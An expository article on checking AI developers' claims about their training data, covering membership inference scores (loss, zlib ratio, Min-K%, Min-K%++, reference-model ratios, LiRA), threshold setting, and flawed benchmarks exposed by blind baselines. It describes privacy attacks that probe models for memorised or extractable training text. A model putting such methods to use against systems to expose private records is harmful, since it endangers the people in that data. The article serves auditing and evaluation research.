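# Statistical Tests of Training Data Claims Run Privately Against a Model

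## Claims about training data and what a private test can check

A training data claim is a statement by an AI developer about the texts it did or did not use to build a model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are trained by a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until they fit a very large collection of text. Training leaves statistical traces of the text in the model. Researchers have spent about a decade building tests for those traces, at first to measure whether models leak private records and more recently to settle copyright disputes. Some of the tests could run inside sealed hardware, so the person checking a claim would learn the result without seeing the weights or the training data.

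A hypothetical developer makes two claims about its model's training data. It says that it trained the model on a licensed corpus of two million articles, for which it pays a news publisher. It also says that it did not train the model on a restricted biology dataset of 100,000 documents about dangerous pathogens, which a government wants to keep out of widely available models. The first is an *inclusion claim*, and the second is an *exclusion claim*.

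Developers make both kinds of claim. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues) cites Apertus, an open model whose makers say they trained it on under-represented languages, and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, which describes filtering to reduce personal information. Exclusion claims can also be part of large legal settlements. Anthropic's USD 1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which won final court approval in July 2026, requires the company to destroy the pirated datasets and certify that it trained no deployed model on them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

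### Why outsiders cannot check, and who would like to

Most people can reach a commercial model only through its website or its API, which lets other software send it prompts and receive answers. Guo and colleagues consider it impossible to verify training claims this way, so the public relies on the developer's reputation. Even with the training code and dataset, an outsider would have to repeat the whole training run at great expense, and random variation could still produce different weights.

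A chatbot's answers reveal little about its training data, as a case before the EU's Court of Justice shows. The Hungarian publisher Like Company alleged that Google had trained Gemini on its articles. But Gemini also retrieves web pages while it composes an answer, so a reply that resembles an article may come from a retrieved page rather than from training. In the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the court that nothing supported the assumption that Google had used the articles in training, but presumed that the chatbot had used them to answer questions.

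Rights holders usually have to rely on the developer's disclosure instead of a check, and they have reason to find it inadequate. In a California copyright case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues, over 17 years, as training material for its AI. The judge found that number "rather fanciful", Law360 reported in *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Regulators mostly collect descriptions of training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary on 12 topics. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

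Benchmark makers have a narrower worry, that a model scores well on their test because the questions were in its training data. It happens by accident too: Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzle test, word for word, in a training set for the open model Olmo 3, whose makers report ZebraLogic scores. (They have since fixed the error.)

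*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why states that sign an agreement limiting AI would need to do more than test each other's public products. Some of the systems that matter are not public, and a dishonest party might recognise the test prompts and doctor its answers. Inspectors may also care about a model's training history as well as its behaviour. The paper describes a limit that affects both example claims. Its methods can check a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because breaking the second rule takes only a small amount of computing. A licensed corpus that makes up a good part of the training data is therefore easier to check for than a hundred thousand biology documents, which could go undetected in the remainder.

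### Prover, verifier and enclave

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The *prover*, here the developer, is the party trying to show that it has kept to a rule, and the *verifier* is the party that checks. Neither trusts the other much. The prover will not hand over weights that were very expensive to produce or text it holds under a confidential licence, and the verifier will not accept a result that the prover computed alone.

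An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed computing environment meant to get around this. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how the hardware keeps data in memory encrypted and decrypts it only when the computation needs it, so that even a compromised operating system cannot read it. In a step called attestation, the hardware also signs a measurement of the program it has loaded, which the verifier can compare with the program both sides agreed on. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a verifier could use such an environment to run arbitrary tests on a model's weights confidentially, but adds that the necessary firmware is lacking. It also lists as unsolved the question of how to verify that a developer did or did not train a model on a given dataset.

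How much a test can find depends on what the program inside the enclave may read. With *text output only*, the program can send prompts and read the replies. For example, it can supply the opening of a news article and check whether the model continues with the article's own next sentences. With *token probabilities*, it can measure how probable the model considers each successive word of any text, including text the model would never produce unprompted. With *full weights and checkpoints* (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training), it can also calculate how the weights would have to change to fit a document better, or compare the model before and after the date the licensed corpus was supposedly added. GradAudit, a test for models that handle images and text, needs access to the weights. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*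 (2026) describes this requirement as a safeguard, since only authorised parties could run the test.

The main advantage of running a test inside an enclave is that the program can use the model's weights while the verifier sees only one line of output. Without an enclave, a verifier who wants a stronger test has to ask for more of the prover's secrets. The enclave only controls who sees what, however, and does not make a weak statistical test any stronger.

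### Why training on a text raises its probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the whole, a tiny number for anything longer than a sentence, so researchers work with its logarithm, the *log-likelihood*, and usually average it per token. The *loss* is the same average with the sign reversed. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens,

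$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.01, and the natural logarithm of that is about −4.61. Dividing by the number of tokens and removing the minus sign gives a loss of about 1.15. A lower loss means the text is more predictable to the model.

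Training lowers this number by computing the loss on a batch of documents and moving every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. If a batch held only the text $x$, a small step of size $\eta$ would change the loss on $x$ by roughly $-\eta\,\lVert \nabla L(x) \rVert^2$, where $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient, which lists how sensitive the loss is to each weight. A square is never negative, so the step makes the text more probable unless the gradient is zero.

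Training on billions of other documents then changes the same weights and may erase most of the effect of any single one. If the remaining effect is a drop in loss from 1.15 to 1.10, the typical probability per token has risen from about 0.32 to 0.33. Two documents that the developer never used can differ by far more than that, because boilerplate is much easier to predict than poetry. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, says that the intuition behind loss-based tests is sound but that the tests built on it have not worked well. The hard part is estimating how predictable a document would have been if the model had not been trained on it.

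### The test as a decision

A document in the training data is a *member* and one outside it is a *non-member*. A test computes a score, such as the loss, from the model's behaviour on a document and flags the document as a member if the score passes a threshold. The *null hypothesis* is that the developer did not train on the document, and the test rejects it when the score would be too surprising if that were true.

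Two rates describe such a rule. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members it wrongly flags, and the *true-positive rate* (TPR), or *power*, is the share of members it catches. A looser threshold raises both. Researchers can compare scores without choosing a threshold by reporting the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores as more member-like than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Nik Khah used the loss of a small open model, OLMo-2 1B, to distinguish sentences from the middle of six famous novels from sentences missing from its main training corpus. Most of the missing sentences were the same kind of sentence with one word changed. The AUC was 0.60. It was 0.83 for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies in that corpus, but that test used only a dozen lines.

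AUC averages over every threshold, but a verifier has to use a single one, usually strict. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argued for reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. In its experiments, the plain loss test identified no members at an FPR of 0.1%.

Even a low FPR can mislead if members are rare. What a verifier wants to know about a flagged document is how likely it is to be a member, and that depends on the *prevalence*, the share of the tested documents that are members. The share of flagged documents that really are members is the *precision*:

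$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{prevalence} \times \text{TPR}}{\text{prevalence} \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \text{prevalence}) \times \text{FPR}}.$$

If 1% of the biology dataset's 100,000 documents entered the training data through a careless web crawl, the verifier's test, with a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 1%, would flag 200 of the 1,000 members and 990 of the 99,000 non-members. Its precision would be 200 out of 1,190, or about 17%, so about five in six flags would be false. On a test set split evenly between members and non-members, as is usual in laboratory studies, the same test would have a precision of 95%. If the developer had truthfully said that it used none of the documents, the test would flag about 1,000 of them.

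Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, call an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95% at a prevalence of 10%. An attack with a TPR of 20% meets that standard only if its FPR is at most about 0.12%. At the 1% prevalence of the biology example, the FPR would have to be about a tenth of that. A verifier can avoid some of this difficulty by testing the collection as a whole, which combines many weak scores, but individual flags are then weak evidence of membership.

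Rejecting the null hypothesis would support the developer's claim about the licensed corpus but contradict the claim about the biology dataset, which is itself the null. A statistical test can only reject a null or fail to reject it, so it cannot confirm the biology claim. A test may find nothing because the claim is true or because the test has little power. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) states that failing to make a model reproduce a text is no evidence that the text was absent from its training data.

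### What counts as being in the training data

All of these error rates assume that each document either is or isn't a member of the training data. For web text, that depends on how membership is defined. Developers who filter their data commonly look for shared runs of characters or tokens, but they choose different lengths. OpenAI used 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta used eight tokens for Llama 3. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what such definitions miss. They trained models from scratch, collected 50-token passages that the models could complete exactly from the first half, deleted those passages from the data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Some of these passages remained in the data as near-copies or shorter fragments, and others, such as counting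 sequences, were predictable. When the filter also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

Near-copies are the largest source of error in verdicts about one particular document. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, studied news stories that circulate in several slightly different versions. They further trained an open model on data that included other versions of a story but not the one under test. Their detector, calibrated to a 1% false positive rate on cases where no version was present, flagged 99.70% of the absent articles. When the other versions were paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the words, a test calibrated to a 5% rate flagged only 10%. The 99.70% result makes a flag very good evidence that the model was trained on some version of the story, but worthless as evidence that the developer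 used this exact file. For this reason, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* counts any text within a stated distance of a training text as a member.

A developer that never opened the publisher's files might therefore pass a test of its claim to have included the licensed corpus, if it scraped free copies of the same articles. A developer could also delete every listed file in the biology dataset and still fail a test of its exclusion claim, because other websites quote the papers at length.

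Translations and summaries raise the opposite difficulty because they keep the content but change the wording. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models on translated benchmark tests. The models' scores rose, and existing detection methods missed the contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data for training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. The best standard filter they tried removed 6.5% of these duplicates. Training on reworded material may not bother a publisher, since copyright protects expression more than facts, but it matters a great deal to a government worried about pathogens. A good summary of a laboratory method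 could teach a model what the original paper would have taught it, without containing any of the paper's sentences.

How often a text appears in the training data also matters. By Nik Khah's count, one sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in OLMo-2's corpus and about ten times in the Pile, another public training corpus. The term "member" covers both cases, as well as a document included only once, which is much harder to detect. Before any test runs, the prover and the verifier therefore have to write down whether "the dataset" means its exact files or any text within some distance of them, and what share of the collection has to be found before the claim counts as false.

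## How a single document is scored for membership

The scores that researchers use to test a single document for membership all require more than the model's text output, but they differ in how much more. The simplest require only the probabilities that the model assigns to the document's own tokens. Others require the probabilities of every token that could have come next, a second model for comparison, or hundreds of extra training runs.

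The approach comes from privacy research, where such a test is called an attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri and colleagues (2016) trained imitations of the target model, called *shadow models*. Because they knew which records each shadow model was trained on, they could train a classifier to distinguish those records from others using the shadow model's outputs, then apply it to the target model. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom and colleagues (2017) found that a much simpler rule, flagging every record with a low loss, came close to the same accuracy. But a low loss may only mean that a text is easy to predict, and most later scores are designed to correct for that.

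### Plain loss

Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a developer trained its model, the *target model*, on a certain text of four tokens. The verifier also has a *reference model*, a comparable model trained without the text. The two models give the tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Target probability | Reference probability | Target log | Reference log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
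| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.693 | −0.916 | +0.223 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.609 | −2.303 | +0.693 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.223 | −0.223 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −2.996 | −3.912 | +0.916 |
| Mean | | | −1.380 | −1.839 | +0.458 |

The plain loss score uses only the target model. It is the loss with its sign reversed, so that a higher score means a more member-like text:

$$S_{\text{loss}}(x) = -L(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t,$$

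where $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of token $t$. For the example the score is −1.380. Some papers report *perplexity* instead, which is the exponential of the loss. Here it is about 3.98, so on average the model was about as uncertain as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens.

The score of −1.380 is very little evidence of membership by itself. A standard software licence might score −0.4 in any competent model, and an obscure poem might score −3.0 even in a model trained on it. A threshold of −1.5 would flag the licence and the example but miss the poem, regardless of which ones the developer trained on.

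In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 200,000 passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and looked for memorised text among the most probable. Many of these passages were just repetitive, such as "I love you" over and over. Others were sequences so common that finding them was uninteresting, such as the numbers from 1 to 100.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* found that, for an image classifier that had fitted its training set perfectly, the examples with the highest losses were reliably non-members, but those with the lowest losses were not reliably members. However, a high loss on a biology paper would not show that a language model's developer had excluded it from training, because language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times and fit it much less closely.

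Averaging also hides evidence in long documents. If the model memorised one paragraph of a 20-page article, the other pages pull the score back towards that of an unseen text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues therefore also tried using the lowest perplexity in any 50-token window. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, cut each document into chunks, compute several scores for each chunk and combine them so that strong evidence in a few chunks can affect the result.

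### Loss divided by compressed length

A cheap correction for easy texts is to ask how far an ordinary file compressor can shrink them. The usual choice is zlib, a common compression library, which saves space mainly by replacing repeated strings. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues divided the log of the model's perplexity by the compressed size. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, use the total log-likelihood rather than the average per token:

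$$S_{\text{zlib}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{t} \ell_t}{\text{compressed length of } x}.$$

Using the total loss matters when documents differ in length. As a document grows, its average loss stays about the same but its compressed size keeps rising. The original ratio, which divides average loss by compressed size, therefore makes long documents look more like members just because they are long.

The total for the example is −5.52. If zlib reduces the text to 20 bytes, the score is −0.276. A more repetitive text with the same total might shrink to 12 bytes and score −0.460, so it would look less like a member. The reasoning is that the model should predict a member better than its compressibility suggests, because the model, unlike zlib, was trained on the text.

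The zlib correction works well on repeated phrases but poorly on most other predictable text. zlib has no training in English, the layout of stock market reports or the standard phrasing of laboratory protocols, so it can't compress such text much, even though any competent language model predicts it well. A formulaic news article can therefore look like a member of the publisher's licensed corpus even if the developer never used it.

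### Min-K%

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed ignoring the easy tokens. A text that the model has not been trained on, they reasoned, usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, such as an unexpected name or an odd turn of phrase. Training on the text should make those words less surprising. Their score, Min-K%, averages the log-likelihood over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

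$$S_{\text{Min-}K}(x) = \frac{1}{|M_K|}\sum_{t \in M_K} \ell_t,$$

where $M_K$ is that set of tokens. They settled on K = 20 after trying values from 10 to 50 on a separate set of texts. Twenty per cent of four tokens is less than one token, so the example needs a larger share. With K = 50 the score uses the tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.05, and the result is (−1.609 − 2.996)/2 = −2.303.

The score needs no more access than plain loss, and it keeps a long run of predictable words from hiding a few difficult ones. But *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to flag unseen text made up of common words. Four plain words with a probability of 0.3 each would score −1.204, well above the example, even if the model had never been trained on them. Training documents full of rare chemical names can be missed, because their least likely tokens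 may stay unlikely after training.

### Min-K%++

A probability of 0.2 can mean quite different things. In the middle of a sentence where dozens of words would fit, it may make a token the model's favourite. Where one other word is almost certain, the same 0.2 makes the token a surprise. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, adjust for this by comparing each token's log-likelihood with what the model itself would expect at that position:

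$$z_t = \frac{\ell_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average log-probability of the next token, with each token in the vocabulary weighted by the probability the model gives it, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation under the same weights. The document's score is the average of the lowest K% of the $z_t$.

The second token of the example has a probability of 0.2. Suppose the model spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly over eight other tokens, at 0.1 each. Then $\mu_t$ is −2.164, $\sigma_t$ is 0.277 and $z_t$ is +2.0. If a single other token has the whole 0.8, $\mu_t$ is −0.500, $\sigma_t$ is 0.555 and $z_t$ is −2.0. Plain loss and Min-K% use the same value, −1.609, in both cases. The four probabilities in the table are not enough to compute $z_t$, because $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ also depend on the probabilities of all the tokens that did not appear. Few commercial APIs reveal those,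 but a program inside an enclave could read them directly.

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the score to work. For data that vary continuously, they rewrite the training objective in a form that favors models that place each training example at or near a local peak of probability, where any small change makes it less likely. They checked this on an image generator by altering single pixels of its training images, and the likelihood fell. Words don't vary continuously, so for text they use a looser condition, that the actual token should be more probable than the alternatives.

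The extension from pixels to words rests more on analogy than on proof. A non-member document with the most predictable word at every position also satisfies the condition. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that every method of this kind may fail on rare and difficult training texts.

### The ratio against a reference model

The scores so far estimate a text's difficulty from the text itself or from the target model. A reference model measures it more directly. If a text is easy for any model, the reference will predict it well too, and subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes the shared part:

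$$S_{\text{ref}}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(\ell_t^{\text{target}} - \ell_t^{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Researchers call this the log-likelihood ratio, because subtracting the logarithms of two probabilities gives the logarithm of their ratio. The target gives the whole example text a probability of 0.004 and the reference gives it 0.00064, so the text is 6.25 times as probable under the target. The natural logarithm of 6.25, divided by four tokens, is +0.458 *nats* (units of the natural logarithm) per token. The software licence, at −0.4 in both models, would score zero. If the reference had also given the example −1.380, the example would score zero too, and there would be no reason to suspect the developer of using it.

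Half of the difference in the example comes from the fourth token, the hardest one, and none comes from the third, which both models predict well. The same subtraction works with other scores. The reference model's Min-50% is −3.107, so the difference is +0.805. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, use only the positions where the target's top prediction is wrong. They divide the sum of the increases in log-probability at those positions by the sum of the decreases. Their reference is the model before it was fine-tuned on the dataset in question.

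Ideally, the reference would be the same model trained on the same data without the document, so that nothing else could explain a difference. Banaei and colleagues grade more realistic substitutes by how close they are to this ideal. A published copy of the weights from before the last stage of training is easy to get but lacks all the training from that stage. A model retrained on the same recipe with the data in a different order is much closer, but the tester needs the recipe and the data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues suggested a smaller model trained on the same data, reasoning that it has less capacity to memorise rare passages.

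A poor reference model causes errors. A target that is generally better than its reference will have a positive ratio on most texts, including unseen ones. A threshold can correct for this if the advantage is constant, but it usually varies by subject. In the publisher's case, the reference might be a checkpoint from before the developer supposedly added the corpus. If the developer also added a lot of other financial news after that checkpoint, the model would get better at predicting financial articles in general, so articles it was never trained on would score higher too. The opposite error occurs when the reference was trained on the document or a copy of it. Both models then predict the document well, so the ratio doesn't show that the target was trained on it.

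Shi and colleagues designed Min-K% to avoid reference models because outsiders rarely know what data to train one on and could not afford to train it. An enclave eases the first problem, since the program could use the developer's own data and checkpoints, but it doesn't make training cheaper.

### LiRA

A ratio of +0.458 may be unusual for one text and ordinary for another, because models trained without a text differ in how well they predict it, and they differ more for some texts than for others. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which estimates this variation by training many models.

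The tester starts with a large pool of data and draws many random halves of it, so that each document falls into about half of the draws. Then they train a shadow model on each draw and score the document under every one of them. This gives two sets of scores, one from models trained with the document (the IN models) and one from models trained without it (the OUT models). The tester fits a normal distribution, the usual bell curve, to each set, and asks under which of the two the target model's score $s$ is more likely:

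$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood ratio test is the most powerful test at any given false-positive rate. Applying the lemma exactly would require the probability of the entire model under each hypothesis, which nobody can calculate, so LiRA uses the probability of one score instead.

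Suppose the OUT models' mean log-likelihoods for the four-token text average −1.839, the same as the single reference model's, and the IN models' average −1.400, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. The target's −1.380 is then about 14 times as likely under the IN curve as under the OUT curve. An *offline* version of LiRA takes less compute because it leaves out the IN models and estimates only how often an OUT model would score at least as high as the target. That probability is about 1.1% here, but it would be about 18% if the OUT models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, even though the ratio would still be +0.458.

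Fitting a bell curve to the scores reduces the number of models a tester has to train. Measuring directly how often a one-in-a-thousand score occurs would take about a thousand models, whereas a fitted curve extends the estimate beyond the scores observed. This works only if the scores follow the curve. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* worked mostly with image classifiers, whose confidence in the right label is a probability $p$ that clusters near 0 or 1. The paper therefore converted $p$ to $\log(p/(1-p))$, which is much closer to normally distributed.

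The method used 256 shadow models for most datasets. Small image classifiers took six minutes each to train, or about a day of computing for all 256, and a tester can reuse them for every document in the pool. The *online* version, with IN models, needs new training runs to test documents outside the pool. For a large language model, even one extra training run is a major expense, and 256 are infeasible. The shadow models also have to resemble the target, and the test loses power when their training data come from a different source than the target's.

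A tester with only one reference model cannot measure the spread for each document. If the tester assumes the spread is the same for all documents, offline LiRA ranks them in the same order as the simple ratio, as Banaei and colleagues point out. They instead estimate the uncertainty from the document's own tokens, dividing the average difference by its standard error. In the example, treating the four tokens as independent gives 0.458/0.210, or about 2.2. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* also uses as few as one reference model, by comparing the document with others from the same population.

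### From a score to a decision

Each of these scores still needs a threshold, and some natural choices aren't safe. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule for reference models that flags a text whenever the target's loss is lower than the reference's, which sets the threshold for the difference at zero. This rule would flag the example, but it would also flag most unseen texts if the target were simply the better model.

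Textbook cut-offs have the same weakness. They assume that non-members average zero, so a standardised score of 2.2 would normally count as significant. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, non-members averaged +3.2, apparently because training on other documents from the same sources had also made the non-members more probable.

Choosing the threshold that classifies the most texts correctly in a mixed sample doesn't help either. Shi and colleagues did this when they looked for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data, using passages from 50 books that ChatGPT appeared to have memorised and from 50 published in 2023. This method counts a false accusation and a missed member as equally bad, and it assumes that half of the tested texts are members.

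The tester has to run the same program on documents the developer is known not to have trained on, because the false-positive rate depends only on how these non-members score. With 1,000 non-members, the tester can set the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, so that ten score above it and the false-positive rate is 1%.

The tester can also report a p-value for each document, which is the share of non-members that score at least as high. Banaei and colleagues count the document itself among them:

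$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{non-members scoring at least } S(x)\}}{1 + n},$$

where $n$ is the number of non-members. If four out of 999 non-members score +0.458 or more, the example's p-value is 0.005. With only 99 non-members it could never fall below 0.01, however high the score, so strict false-positive rates require large sets of documents that the developer certainly did not use.

The non-members used to set the threshold should also match the tested documents in subject. If a single threshold covers several subjects, it is largely determined by the subject whose non-members score highest, and members from the other subjects must exceed a threshold that has little to do with them. Setting a separate threshold for each subject avoids this but requires enough non-members in every subject. The calculation also assumes that the tested documents would score like the non-members if the developer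 had trained on neither, which is false in many published evaluations.

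## Why reported false-positive rates are often wrong

A false-positive rate applies only to documents like the non-members used to measure it. For most commercial models, researchers have no non-members that match the training data, because the developers don't publish that data or set aside a comparable sample. Researchers therefore collect documents the developer could not have used, usually because they are newer than the model. Newer documents differ from older ones in many ways besides membership, and a test can score well by detecting those differences.

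### Old articles against new ones

WikiMIA, a widely used set of test documents, is a clear example of this problem. Shi and colleagues built it from Wikipedia pages about events to evaluate Min-K%. The members date from before 2017 and the non-members from after the start of 2023, so the set suits models trained between those dates. The best published attack, Min-K%++, caught 43.2% of the members at an FPR of 5%. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did better without consulting any model. They called a text a member if the latest date it mentioned fell before 2023, which caught 52.3% of the members at the same FPR. They then trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it caught 94.7% of the members among articles it had not been trained on.

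A classifier like this, which has no access to the model, is a *blind baseline*. It cannot detect memorisation, so its success shows only that the two groups of articles have different contents. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.99 for a classifier using word counts on WikiMIA. The most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023".

The 5% rate holds only for articles from 2023 or later. A model trained in 2020 will probably predict an article about 2015 better than one about 2023, whether or not the developer used it, so a verifier who sets the threshold on the newer articles could flag many older ones that the developer never used.

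Maini and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with published training data and a validation set kept out of training. They replaced WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia text from the validation set and kept the newer articles. Pythia had trained on neither group, so a sound test should have had an AUC of 0.5. Min-K% reached 0.7, about the same as with the real members. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% FPR on the newer articles would wrongly flag about 18% of the older validation text.

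*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) similarly attributed the high scores reported on WikiMIA to the newer articles sharing a different amount of wording with the training data. According to Das and colleagues, the paper's experiments also showed that attacks on the Pythia models became more successful as the non-members became more recent.

### Closer matching and what it misses

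Researchers have tried to choose non-members that resemble the members more closely. Das and colleagues examined eight evaluation sets and found a blind baseline that beat the best published attack on every one. The table below shows six of them. In each row, both methods are tested on the same documents, but only the attack can use a model.

| Evaluation set | Members and non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
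|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia events before 2017; after 2023 began | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books GPT-3 had memorised; books first published in or after 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Scientific papers, all dates | Papers up to February 2023; papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers, adjacent months | Papers from February 2023; papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
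| Project Gutenberg | Old books added to the site before February 2019; after it | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions; captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

Small differences were enough to identify members in the Project Gutenberg set. Its creators knew that old and new books would differ, so they restricted both groups to works first published between 1850 and 1910. They separated the groups by when volunteers had added the books to the free online library. But the library had meanwhile changed the ending of its web links from ".htm" to ".html", and such details identified over half of the members at an FPR of 1%. When Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, their baseline still identified 16.6%. Meeus and colleagues cut off the first and last tenth of every book, where most of the standard notices are, and word counts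 still gave an AUC of 0.89. The books added later contained fewer old spellings, such as "mediæval", and fewer racial slurs.

The LAION-MI captions show why two groups that match on average can still produce a false result. The non-member captions were machine-translated into English, then filtered to keep those that a classifier could not easily distinguish from the member captions. Stray Russian letters and unusual spacing characters still appeared almost exclusively in the members. A few such oddities hardly affect the average, but they can distort a test at an FPR of 1%, which depends on the most extreme documents in each group.

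Official training and test sets can have the same flaw. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, tested Audio Flamingo 3, an open model that takes recordings as input. Their attack had an AUC of 0.938 on LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading aloud. A blind baseline that used only acoustic properties, such as pitch and loudness, reached 0.998, and another that used features such as the recording's length and file size reached 1.0. The attack's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the acoustic baseline's, which suggests that both relied on the same differences between the training and test recordings. The same attack did little better than guessing on two collections whose training and test recordings matched.

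Dong and colleagues also ran a variation on the swap test, comparing training recordings from one collection with training recordings from another. Although every recording was a member, the attack separated some pairs of collections perfectly by detecting differences between the collections.

When a blind baseline beats an attack, the attack may still have detected some memorisation, but the evaluation can't show how much. A baseline that does no better than guessing doesn't guarantee that the evaluation is sound. Meeus and colleagues point out that word counts are a crude measure and that a better classifier might find a difference they miss. They identified at least ten new attacks evaluated on flawed sets. The errors also affect research on unlearning, because other researchers had used the same sets to judge whether a model had "unlearned" some of its data.

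### Removing duplicates from only one group

The natural remedy is to split a collection at random before training. In the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, this removed the differences that word counts can detect. Meeus and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven parts of it, close to the chance level of 0.5. But a random split of web text leaves near-copies on both sides, so many supposed non-members are partly in the training data. In the Pile's Wikipedia articles, an average of 32.5% of the seven-word runs in non-members also occurred in the training data, and for GitHub code the average was 76.9%.

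MIMIR, a popular benchmark based on the Pile, excludes non-members that overlap too much with the training data but does not filter members in the same way. The remaining non-members are unusual, so the two groups no longer match. With the stricter of MIMIR's two filters, word counts separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.86 for GitHub code, 0.80 for mathematics problems and 0.78 for medical papers. The milder filter caused little mismatch except in GitHub code, where the AUC was 0.68.

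In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the flaw with a pair of rare duplicate documents. The developer's deduplication removes one if both are in the training set but keeps both if they are in the validation set, because the filter compares validation documents only with training documents. The correct procedure is to deduplicate the whole collection before splitting it, which nobody can do once the model exists. Wang and colleagues instead take a checkpoint from partway through training and compare documents the model had already processed with those that came later in the shuffled training order. On this split, blind baselines did no better than guessing.

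The flaw is easy to overlook. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) says MIMIR has no large differences between the groups because its documents were in random order before the split. According to the figures from Meeus and colleagues, this is true of the data made with the milder filter, except for GitHub, but not of the data made with the stricter filter.

### Earlier warnings from image classifiers

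Doubts about false positives are older than the work on language models. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, reproduced an attack on three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures. The attack was right 79% to 88% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 39% to 65% of the non-members as training data. The papers they examined had not reported this false-positive rate.

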